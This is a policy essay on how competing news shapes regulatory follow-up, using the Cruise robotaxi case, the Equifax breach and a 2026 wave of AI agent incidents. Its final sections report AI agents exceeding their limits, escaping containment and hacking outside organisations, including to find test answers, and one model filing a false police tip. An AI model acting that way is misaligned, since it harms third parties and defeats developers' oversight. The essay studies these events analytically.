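### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car unit. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023). The department (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need. Five days after the collision, Hamas attacked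 Israel, and the attack and the war that followed dominated the news for weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2023 | The Cruise taxi runs over the pedestrian and drags her |
| 3 October | Cruise shows the DMV a video that ends before the dragging |
| 7 October | Hamas attacks Israel |
| 11 October | Cruise's ten-day report to NHTSA leaves out the dragging |
| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video |
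| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 3 November | Cruise describes the dragging in a required report to NHTSA for the first time |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA announces a $1.5 million penalty |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits giving NHTSA a false record and agrees to pay $500,000 |

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits mainly because it judged the cars unsafe, since the taxi had moved with a person underneath it, and because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not mentioning that movement at the meeting on 3 October. The DMV learned of the dragging only from another government agency, and it then asked Cruise for the rest of the video.

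The suspension took effect at once. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, but the suspension would have stayed in place in the meantime. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date and required Cruise to meet the department's requirements before it could get its permits back. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. It soon halted driverless operations nationwide, and about a month after the collision it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported.

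The federal penalties took about a year to arrive. A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Neither Cruise's one-day report nor its ten-day report described the dragging, according to its consent order with NHTSA. Cruise maintained that it had reviewed the matter in good faith, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. The company had to pay $1.5 million, submit a plan for improving its reports, and meet NHTSA every quarter for two years, with an optional third year. NHTSA also opened an investigation into possible defects in the cars, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*.

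Prosecutors then charged Cruise with providing a false record to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The company admitted this in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* and Claims Journal (2024). California's Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates driverless taxis, reached a separate $112,500 settlement with Cruise, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

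These payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a unit of General Motors. The suspension was probably the heavier penalty, because it immediately stopped Cruise's driverless taxi business in California. The DMV imposed it while the war was filling the news.

### Why the regulators still acted

The war may have reduced coverage of Cruise, but we cannot tell by how much. Reporters had several days to cover the collision before the Hamas attack, but the DMV did not publish its account of the dragging and the incomplete video until more than two weeks after the attack. Bloomberg still covered the suspension the day it happened (Hull and Welch, 2023, *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*). Any loss of coverage was a coincidence, because Cruise withheld the information from the DMV four days before the attack and could not have been counting on the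 war to distract anyone.

Regulators were already watching Cruise. After an earlier collision between a Cruise taxi and a fire truck, the DMV had asked the company to cut its fleet by half, according to InsideEVs. San Francisco had asked the Public Utilities Commission to set safety requirements before letting driverless taxis expand in the city, according to the city's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Earlier publicity may have helped create this interest. The case shows that regulators can act while public attention is elsewhere, but they might have been slower to act against an unknown company.

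Because Cruise needed a permit, the DMV could stop its driverless cars without going to court or waiting for NHTSA to finish investigating. It did so 11 days after receiving the full video. An agency without that power would have had to build a case while the cars stayed on the road, and its leaders might have needed public support to keep going.

The reporting rules brought the collision to NHTSA's attention within a day, regardless of what was in the news. Cruise's reports were incomplete, but the rules let NHTSA penalise the company for the omissions without first proving that the cars were defective. The written reports also gave officials something to act on a year later, when public interest had probably faded.

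Having several regulators also helped, though partly by luck. If the other agency had not mentioned the dragging, the DMV might have kept relying on a video that stopped too early. Requiring regulators to share crash evidence would make such discoveries more reliable.

Most software companies do not need a permit to operate, so a regulator cannot respond to a hidden data leak by suspending one, as the DMV did after the dragging. It usually has to open an investigation and prove a violation before it can impose a penalty. When other news has kept the public from hearing about the leak, few people will notice if the regulator never investigates.

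## Whether legislators act when public attention is brief or divided

Regulators can use only the powers that legislators have given them. Congress could require software companies to hold permits, as California requires of driverless taxi companies, or let an agency fine a company for its first data leak. But a new law usually takes months or years, and a failure may hold the public's attention for only a few days. Legislators also have to win elections, so they have more reason than regulators to care whether the public is watching.

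### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in American domestic problems depends less on how bad the problems are than on a regular cycle of alarm and boredom. The cycle has five stages, which can vary in length:

1. Pre-problem: the harm exists and may already alarm some experts, but most people have not noticed it. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public becomes interested.
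2. Alarmed discovery: a dramatic event makes people aware of the problem. They are alarmed, but also confident that politicians can solve it quickly.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Drivers dislike smog, for example, but they also like driving.
4. Decline: people become discouraged or bored, or avoid a subject they find threatening. By then another problem is usually causing alarm.
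5. Post-problem: the issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

Downs expected only some problems to follow this path. Those most likely to do so harm a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not exciting enough to hold attention by themselves. Poor data security fits this description fairly well, because most people whose records leak never notice any harm and stronger protection would cost companies money.

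Other news can interrupt the cycle at the start, by preventing a failure from causing alarm, or shorten it later, by drawing public attention away sooner. Losing attention later may do less damage, because agencies and programmes that governments create while interest is high usually survive. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up early in the War on Poverty. It was still running after the public had lost interest in poverty, though with much less money than it needed.

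*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisational activity in government peaked during the period of greatest public concern or immediately afterwards. The concern may not have caused the activity, since both could have been responses to the same events, but the timing suggests that reformers cannot count on years of public interest.

### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later defined it more strictly. In Birkland's definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls on a particular area or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential"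 because nobody can know in advance how much attention they will get. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) used his definition in *During Disaster* to judge whether COVID-19 qualified.

A hidden data leak meets these conditions less well than an oil spill. Its victims may live all over the country and have nothing else in common, so they are harder to organise. If the company tells a regulator privately weeks before it tells the public, people do not all discover the problem at the same time.

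According to DeLeo and colleagues, an event is more likely to influence policy if it is sudden and severe, and if people describe its causes in a way that points towards a solution. Existing institutions also matter, including which agencies are responsible and whether the problem falls within one policy area or several. Birkland's lecture slides, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, also list media coverage and the mobilisation of people to speak about the issue as factors. Competing news reduces media coverage and may also make mobilisation harder.

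Even a severe, widely covered event may change little. Birkland knew of only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced state policy as much as the other disasters in the lecture. School shootings get enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws, partly because opposing groups use the attention to promote rival explanations and solutions. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which changed how the country prevents and responds to spills.

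The opportunity to change policy is short, lasting roughly as long as the public and the media focus on the disaster and the recovery. But one event is often not enough to create that opportunity, according to research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, and policy tends to change after people have experienced a problem repeatedly. A second failure is therefore probably the best chance to change policy after a missed opportunity, because it is news itself and gives journalists a reason to bring up the first failure.

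An official report is less likely to revive an issue by itself. Kingdon thought that officials often paid attention to statistics and evaluations only after a crisis. A report that few people read at first may still be useful months later, if another company makes the same mistake and legislators want a ready-made list of remedies. A trial has some of the same limits, but it can also produce new evidence and a dramatic scene for reporters to cover.

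In Downs's account, a problem that has already alarmed the public draws attention more easily than one that never has. It keeps a higher average level of attention, and people can connect it to their later worries. A failure that other news crowds out on its first day should therefore be at a greater disadvantage than one that loses public interest after a few months, unless another failure soon brings the attention the first one missed.

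### How members of Congress vote when voters are distracted

These theories explain when a problem reaches legislators, but not how legislators vote on it. In *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018) tested whether members of the US House of Representatives side more with their donors when other news distracts voters.

Interest groups give money to politicians who already agree with them, so simply comparing donations and votes would not answer this question. The researchers instead tested whether the relationship between donations and votes changed immediately after a natural disaster. Because disasters strike by chance, votes just before and just after one should otherwise be similar.

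The study covered 1,525 bills that reached a final vote in the House between 2005 and October 2017 and on which at least one interest group had taken a position. It compared each member's vote with the total donations the member had received from groups on each side of the bill. Members voted with the side that had given them more about 81% of the time. For example, Patrick McHenry voted for a bill to weaken consumer protections in car lending after receiving $254,050 from groups that supported it and $1,000 from groups that opposed it.

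The researchers then identified 200 large, sudden natural disasters in the United States and measured how much time the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news gave to politics around each one. On the day a disaster struck, political coverage fell by about 0.6 minutes from its usual level of roughly nine minutes per half-hour newscast. It returned to normal after about three days. Some disasters had a much larger effect. When Superstorm Sandy struck in October 2012, political coverage fell to about half its usual amount, even though a presidential election was just over a week away.

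In simplified form, their model of voting is:

vote with larger donors = β × net donations + γ × net donations × disaster + other factors

Net donations are the difference between what the two sides gave, in units of $100,000. The coefficient β measures how strongly donations and votes normally go together, and γ measures how much that relationship changes around a disaster. The other factors include the individual member, the month and the day of the week.

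Normally, an extra $100,000 was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points in the chance of voting with the larger donors (β ≈ 0.020). The figure rose by 3.5 points to 5.5 on the day of a disaster, and was 4.5 the following day. The relationship between money and votes was more than twice as strong as usual on both days, then began to return to normal.

This made little difference to most votes, however, because the median gap between the two sides' donations was only $5,000. At that gap, a disaster raised the chance that a legislator voted with the side that donated more by about 0.2 percentage points. At the average gap of about $30,000, the increase was 1.1 points, and at McHenry's gap it would be about 9 points, if the relationship stays linear for such large sums. Shifts of this size could change the result of a close vote, but not of most others.

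Disasters might also change votes for reasons unrelated to public attention. The effect remained when the researchers excluded members from the affected states, which suggests that it did not come from members being preoccupied with damage at home. If party leaders had made bills more attractive by adding disaster relief, support should have risen among all members. Instead, members moved towards "yes" if their donors supported the bill and towards "no" if their donors opposed it. The researchers also found no sign that leaders hurried sensitive bills to a vote after a disaster, whereas presidents seem to time executive orders around the news.

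A loss of 36 seconds on the evening news seems too small on its own to change how anyone votes, so Kaplan and colleagues treat it as a sign of a wider loss of attention, which would include local newspapers and everyday conversation. They could not, however, observe how much scrutiny members expected. They also do not claim that donations buy votes. When fewer people are watching, members may feel free to follow their own opinions, which happen to match those of their donors. Every vote stays on the public record, and an opponent can still use it at the next election, so the reduction in accountability is probably small.

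Large foreign disasters hardly reduced political coverage and did not affect voting, which supports the idea that distraction was responsible. A parallel study by Balles, Matter and Stutzer reached almost the same main result using nearly the same data, though it also included shootings and terrorist attacks. The similar result makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but the study is not an independent test.

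The House study covers only bills that reached a final vote, which most bills never do. It therefore cannot show whether competing news makes committees or party leaders less willing to take up a bill.

### Why voters reward relief more than prevention

Voters who are paying attention may still give politicians poor incentives. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 US counties from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending was mostly direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending covered things like flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

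Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

There are several possible reasons why voters may judge politicians on disaster relief more than preparation. Someone who receives a relief cheque knows what the government has done, but nobody can see the damage that a flood barrier prevented. The barrier may also prevent damage only after the president who paid for it has left office. Journalists are more likely to report a dramatic rescue than routine preparation, so news coverage can also encourage voters to focus on relief. The study measured how people voted and was not designed to find out which of these reasons mattered most.

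The same problem could arise after a technology failure. After a data leak, a legislator can demand that the company compensate the victims and take credit for the payments before the next election. Stricter security rules impose immediate costs on many companies, and it is harder to take credit for the leaks they prevent. Public attention after a failure may therefore lead more readily to compensation for its victims than to measures that would protect people from future failures.

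This is an inference from a different kind of policy. The voters in the study were judging presidents on government spending, whereas a company normally pays the compensation after a data leak, so legislators may get less credit for it. Legislators also do sometimes act on prevention, as they did with the law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

### The Equifax breach of 2017

On 7 September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax announced that attackers had accessed the personal information of 143 million Americans, a figure it later raised to about 147 million. Credit bureaus collect records of people's borrowing and sell them to lenders, so most of the victims had never chosen to be Equifax's customers. The stolen data included names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, which thieves can use to borrow money in someone else's name.

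Hurricane Irma had devastated parts of the Caribbean and was approaching Florida, where officials were ordering evacuations. Texas was still recovering from Hurricane Harvey.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | The government warns companies about a flaw in Apache Struts, a software package that Equifax uses |
| May to July 2017 | Attackers use the flaw to copy records |
| 29 July 2017 | Equifax discovers the intrusion |
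| 7 September 2017 | Equifax announces the breach |
| 10 September 2017 | Hurricane Irma reaches Florida |
| 3–5 October 2017 | Four congressional panels question Equifax's former chief executive |
| 24 May 2018 | Free credit freezes become law |
| 22 July 2019 | Equifax agrees to a settlement with federal and state authorities |

Equifax told the public about the breach 40 days after discovering it. The company could not have planned from the start to announce it during Hurricane Irma, because the storm had not yet formed. Without evidence that Equifax held back a finished announcement until the hurricane threatened Florida, chance is the better explanation for the overlap.

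Hurricane Irma probably took some coverage from the Equifax breach, particularly in Florida. But the breach affected nearly half the US population, and Congress responded quickly. Richard Smith, who had stepped down as chief executive in late September, testified before two House panels and two Senate panels in three days. The hearings went ahead even though the first came two days after a gunman killed dozens of people at a concert in Las Vegas, an attack that dominated the news.

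The main change to federal law came eight months after the announcement and made credit freezes free nationwide. A freeze stops most new lenders from seeing a person's credit record, which makes it harder for a thief to open an account in that person's name. Credit bureaus had charged for freezes in many states, often up to $10 each time. The change was useful, but it left people to protect themselves after a leak and did not require credit bureaus to secure their data better.

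Congress included free credit freezes in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, a law whose main purpose was to loosen banking rules. The measure was cheap and popular, and the bill already had enough support to pass, so the measure did not depend on public anger about Equifax alone.

In the 2019 settlement, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million and possibly $700 million. Up to $425 million of this was for compensation and credit monitoring. People who already had credit monitoring could ask for up to $125 in cash instead, but the settlement set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full. So many applied that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) soon warned them to expect much less.

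The settlement also required Equifax to run a stronger security programme and have outside experts assess it. This was a preventive measure, but it came from regulators and applied only to Equifax. Legislators had not extended it to the rest of the industry.

### Why the broader bills failed

Several members of Congress proposed broader rules. In January 2018 the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner introduced a bill to give the FTC power to supervise security at credit bureaus and to impose automatic penalties for breaches, starting at $100 for each person affected, up to a limit based on the company's revenue. The senators estimated that Equifax would have had to pay at least $1.5 billion under the bill, more than twice the maximum in the eventual settlement. Other bills would have set a national deadline for announcing breaches or made it a crime to conceal one. None of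 these bills became law.

Competing news was probably not the main reason the Warren and Warner bill failed, since Congress did pay attention to Equifax. Members had been proposing national rules on data breaches since the mid-2000s, and those bills had failed in both quiet and busy news periods. Fading public interest is a more plausible part of the explanation, because the bill appeared four months after the announcement. But it is hard to separate lost interest from opposition that would have stopped the bill anyway.

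Party division was a more serious obstacle. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2017 and 2018 and were generally less willing than Democrats to impose new penalties. Many Republicans and businesses also wanted one national standard to replace the states' differing rules, while many Democrats would not accept one that weakened the strictest state laws.

The breach did little to change these positions. On 24 October 2017, when public anger was still recent and intense, the Senate voted to repeal a rule that would have made it easier for customers to join together to sue banks and other financial companies, including credit bureaus in some cases. Democrats opposed the repeal, all but two Republicans supported it, and Vice President Mike Pence broke the tie. The House had already voted for the repeal on 25 July, four days before Equifax discovered the breach.

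Lobbying probably mattered too, but its effect is harder to isolate. Equifax spent about $1 million on federal lobbying in 2016. On the day Equifax announced the breach, a House subcommittee discussed a bill to limit the damages that credit bureaus could face in some lawsuits. That bill stalled after the breach became public. Public attention may therefore have been enough to block a bill that helped the industry, but not enough to pass one that placed new burdens on it. Banks and retailers also disagreed over who should pay to protect data, so legislators faced opposition from several industries.

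The division of work between committees made agreement harder still. In the House, the Financial Services Committee handles credit bureaus and banks, while Energy and Commerce oversees the FTC and much of consumer protection. The Senate divides the work similarly. This helped produce hearings, because several committees could claim the subject, but a broad bill needed the cooperation of committees that did not want to give up control. DeLeo and colleagues likewise say that the response to an event depends on whether the problem spans several policy areas.

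Congress also had later opportunities to act. A House committee concluded in December 2018 that Equifax could have prevented the breach, and a Senate subcommittee published another critical report in March 2019. A week after the settlement that July, the bank Capital One announced a breach affecting about 100 million people in the United States. In February 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with the Equifax attack. The reports, the second breach and the criminal charges each brought the subject back into the news, but Congress still did not pass a general data security law, and a quieter news week in September 2017 would probably not have changed that.

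## What followed the AI agent incidents of July to October 2026

Data security kept returning to the news for about two and a half years after the Equifax breach. In 2026, AI was the subject of a similar series of bad news stories in less than three months, as several developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, such as running programs and visiting websites, with little human direction. These were AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside the limits its developer had set.

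### What the companies disclosed

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents off the internet. They got online anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained some private data and login credentials but did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. Chris Painter of the AI evaluation group METR later told senators that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents in the test took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

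Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. It could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose it was. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, calling the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

That announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its test runs. On 30 July it disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also disclosed that an agent in one of its tests had tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it.

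On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the incidents first, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Irregular, an outside company, had been running the security tests in both Google's case and Anthropic's.

The public did not feel any of these incidents directly, and even some of the victims learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them.

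### What officials and companies did next

The table lists the main responses by how much force they had. A company can refuse or abandon a voluntary step. Investigative steps are meant to gather information, and binding steps have the force of law.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | The White House says that its technology adviser is monitoring the situation | Investigative, informally |
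| 23 July | House members propose a "kill switch" bill and a bill on security audits | Binding only if passed |
| 31 July | Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee ask OpenAI for a briefing | Investigative |
| 4 August | The White House and AI companies meet and settle on a framework | Voluntary |
| 10 August | House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigative |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Investigative |
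| 28 September | News appears that OpenAI has paused training of its most capable models | Voluntary |
| 29 September | A campaign group sues OpenAI | Binding only if the court issues an order |
| 29 September | AI companies sign an accord with the White House | Voluntary |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing, which OpenAI's chief executive declines to attend | Investigative |
| 3 December | The White House sets out a deadline for six companies to hire outside auditors | Voluntary |

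None of these steps in itself legally required a developer to change how it tests its models.

The first official reaction was quick. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The FBI declined to comment, Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

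House members proposed their two bills the same day. One would let federal authorities halt AI models, and the other would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors had probably already been working on these and used the incident to promote them.

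The White House preferred agreements to rules. At a meeting on 4 August, it settled on a voluntary framework with the leading AI companies, according to Nolan (2026), but did not publish the details. The final version contained no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc", Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration had tried not to make its executive order on AI regulatory, according to CyberScoop (2026).

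Members of Congress mostly asked questions. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked why OpenAI seemed to have missed the attack while it was happening. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 10 August letters to OpenAI, with 29 signatures, and to Anthropic, with 22, called for hearings. Democrats were the minority in the House and could not call hearings themselves.

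Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, was in a stronger position. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to the hearing, which went ahead with outside witnesses.

The hearing came 71 days after OpenAI's announcement. The first hearing on the Equifax breach came 26 days after the company announced it, and Equifax's former chief executive appeared in person. Congress is normally in recess in August, which explains part of the difference. The Equifax breach had also exposed the records of nearly half the population, who could demand answers from their representatives, whereas few voters had any connection to Hugging Face.

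Senators divided less neatly by party than they had over Equifax. Hawley wanted developers to be liable for the damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it." Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. More news coverage would not settle that disagreement, but it might force senators to vote on it.

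The lawsuit depends less on public interest. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that filed it, accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-access law and wants an injunction barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". Unless the group drops or settles the case, a judge will have to deal with it even if newspapers stop covering it.

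The accord of 29 September was another set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). It became more specific in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline makes it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise but doesn't create a penalty for breaking it.

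### Whether voluntary steps changed anything

OpenAI and Anthropic changed some of their practices before anyone could have forced them to. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It also paused AI training, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). OpenAI delayed some training runs, restricted internet access further and used more computing power to monitor its models.

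On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around internet restrictions again and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within about 15 minutes, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Pauses Training Of Its Most Capable Models* (2026). In July, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for days, and OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack until 20 July, the day after an alert. Detection seems to have improved a great deal after OpenAI's changes, though this is only one case and involved a different task. The restrictions had still failed, and OpenAI paused training, testing and some other uses of its most capable models while it checked new controls.

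It is hard to say how much public pressure contributed to this. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop agents from breaking into its research systems, as they had also done in July. But it published far more about the incident than the repairs required, while answering questions from Congress and journalists.

### What else was in the news

The evidence on competing news is patchy. The men's football World Cup, which the United States co-hosted, ended on 19 July. Hugging Face announced its breach in the tournament's last week, and OpenAI took responsibility two days after the final. Like the Olympics, the World Cup was scheduled years in advance and had no connection with AI.

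Hugging Face's announcement seems to have attracted less attention than OpenAI's. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared four days after it, whereas OpenAI's announcement drew a White House response and two bills within two days. Football may have contributed to the difference. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI, one of the world's best-known AI companies, had now admitted that its own models were responsible.

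Other subjects also competed for attention in late July. News outlets were still covering the conflict with Iran, which had begun in February. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* placed a link to its Iran coverage above Sherman (2026), *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, and *Fortune* listed a story about Tehran's allies beside Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. Arizona had just held congressional primaries, and the *Washington Examiner* attached a video about them to Baeza Garcia (2026), *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*.

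In September, ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) appeared with a list of popular stories that included a cargo plane crash that killed five people in Miami, an emergency slide that opened by accident on Air Force One, and an airline passenger restrained with duct tape. At least on that website, these stories competed with the senators' questions to OpenAI for readers' attention.

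Almost any week has other news, so these examples do not show that late July or September was unusually busy. Researchers would need to compare news pressure in those periods with the rest of the year.

Even good figures for news pressure would not show how competing news affected the follow-up, because nobody observed the same incidents in a quieter period. With less other news, Congress might have held its hearing sooner. It might equally have waited until September because of the recess, or until senators had OpenAI's report to ask about. Eisensee and Strömberg used more than 5,000 disasters to detect a fall of about four percentage points in the chance of coverage. If the effect were the same for a dozen AI disclosures, we would expect other news to reduce coverage by about half a story in total, which is too little to detect by comparing a dozen cases.

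### New disclosures and renewed attention

A story that produces no new facts usually fades. The Hugging Face incident kept producing them:

- On 29 July, Hugging Face's own analysis counted more than 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).
- Anthropic disclosed its three incidents the next day.
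- In early August, OpenAI executives told a conference in Las Vegas that agents had begun working together without permission in May, Fortune (2026) reports.
- OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, and it emerged that the company had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- By 10 September, researchers had found further unauthorised activity by agents, as TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes.
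- Google's incidents followed on 18 September, and news of OpenAI's latest one on 28 September.

From 16 July to 28 September, new disclosures came no more than about three weeks apart. The longest gap was in August, between the Las Vegas conference and OpenAI's report, and House Democrats sent their letters during it.

Hawley's inquiry is the best evidence that new disclosures renewed official interest. He opened it 50 days after OpenAI's first announcement but two weeks after the company's technical report. He attributed the decision to "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said OpenAI had been reckless to continue testing after noticing its agents' behaviour. Much of what the public knew about the continued testing came from the technical report.

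OpenAI had promised the report in July, when interest was highest, so it had to publish it or explain why it hadn't, even if people had moved on by late August. Congress and journalists could extract a promise while the story was new and get the evidence later. This worked partly because OpenAI chose to be fairly candid. If it had published only a few pages of reassurance, Hawley would have had much less to investigate.

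We still can't tell whether attention fell and recovered or stayed high throughout. Daily article counts would help. A sharp drop in mid-August followed by a jump after 26 August would indicate a revival. If the count hardly dropped, the new disclosures may have kept attention from fading. It would also help to separate articles that reported new facts from those that only mentioned Hugging Face while discussing something else, since writers can keep citing a famous incident as an example long after most people have stopped thinking about it.

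### Did AI incidents compete with one another?

Related stories can reinforce each other, as Zhu found for the recession and Litterer and colleagues found for topics in online news. In 2026, one AI incident also led to the discovery of others, when OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its records. Anthropic's three incidents might otherwise have stayed hidden, since the victims it reached had noticed nothing. Research that starts with published announcements would miss this kind of reinforcement, because it happens before there is anything to cover.

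Coverage probably also reinforced itself. Concern about AI was already high when OpenAI came forward (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected Anthropic's disclosure to "add fuel" to existing debates. In September, Hawley used recent warnings about the existential risk of AI to support his inquiry into a specific breach (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). The day before Hawley signed his letter, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought AI companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News suggested that lawmakers were also responding to his announcement.

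Follow-up concentrated on OpenAI. It received the larger of the two House letters and faced the Senate inquiry and the lawsuit, and its incident was the main example at the hearing. Anthropic's and Google's models had each broken into three organisations, so one would not expect this difference from the number of victims.

OpenAI's incident may have taken up much of the attention available for all of the incidents. It was also more alarming, because its agents found previously unknown flaws and cooperated on a large scale, whereas Anthropic's and Google's used basic techniques after mistakes in the test set-up left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making a similar comparison in its disclosure, but the difference is real. Officials would have reason to focus on OpenAI both because its incident was more severe and because it drew attention away from the others,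 and these cases cannot show how much each mattered.

Disclosing late may also have helped Google, because by 18 September an AI agent breaking into a company during a test was no longer a new kind of story. Google confirmed the incidents on a Friday, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them, so the day is poor evidence of strategic timing. The earlier delay is more significant. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google kept quiet for months. Irregular said it notified the companies concerned in late July, which would make the delay about seven weeks unless Google already knew. Anthropic went public six days after identifying its incidents. Google told the affected companies, but Congress had passed no law requiring it to tell anyone else, and the public might never have heard about the incidents if the *Journal* had not found out.

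How companies described these events could also influence the follow-up. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected to the idea that a model had "gone rogue" because it shifted blame from the company that ran the experiment to the software. A "kill switch" seems like a natural remedy to people who blame the model, while those who see a badly contained experiment are more likely to ask for safety standards or damages. Hawley talked about models "going rogue" but still blamed developers and wanted companies to pay.

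### Friday 9 October 2026

On 9 October, AI companies produced three unwelcome stories in one day.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal.

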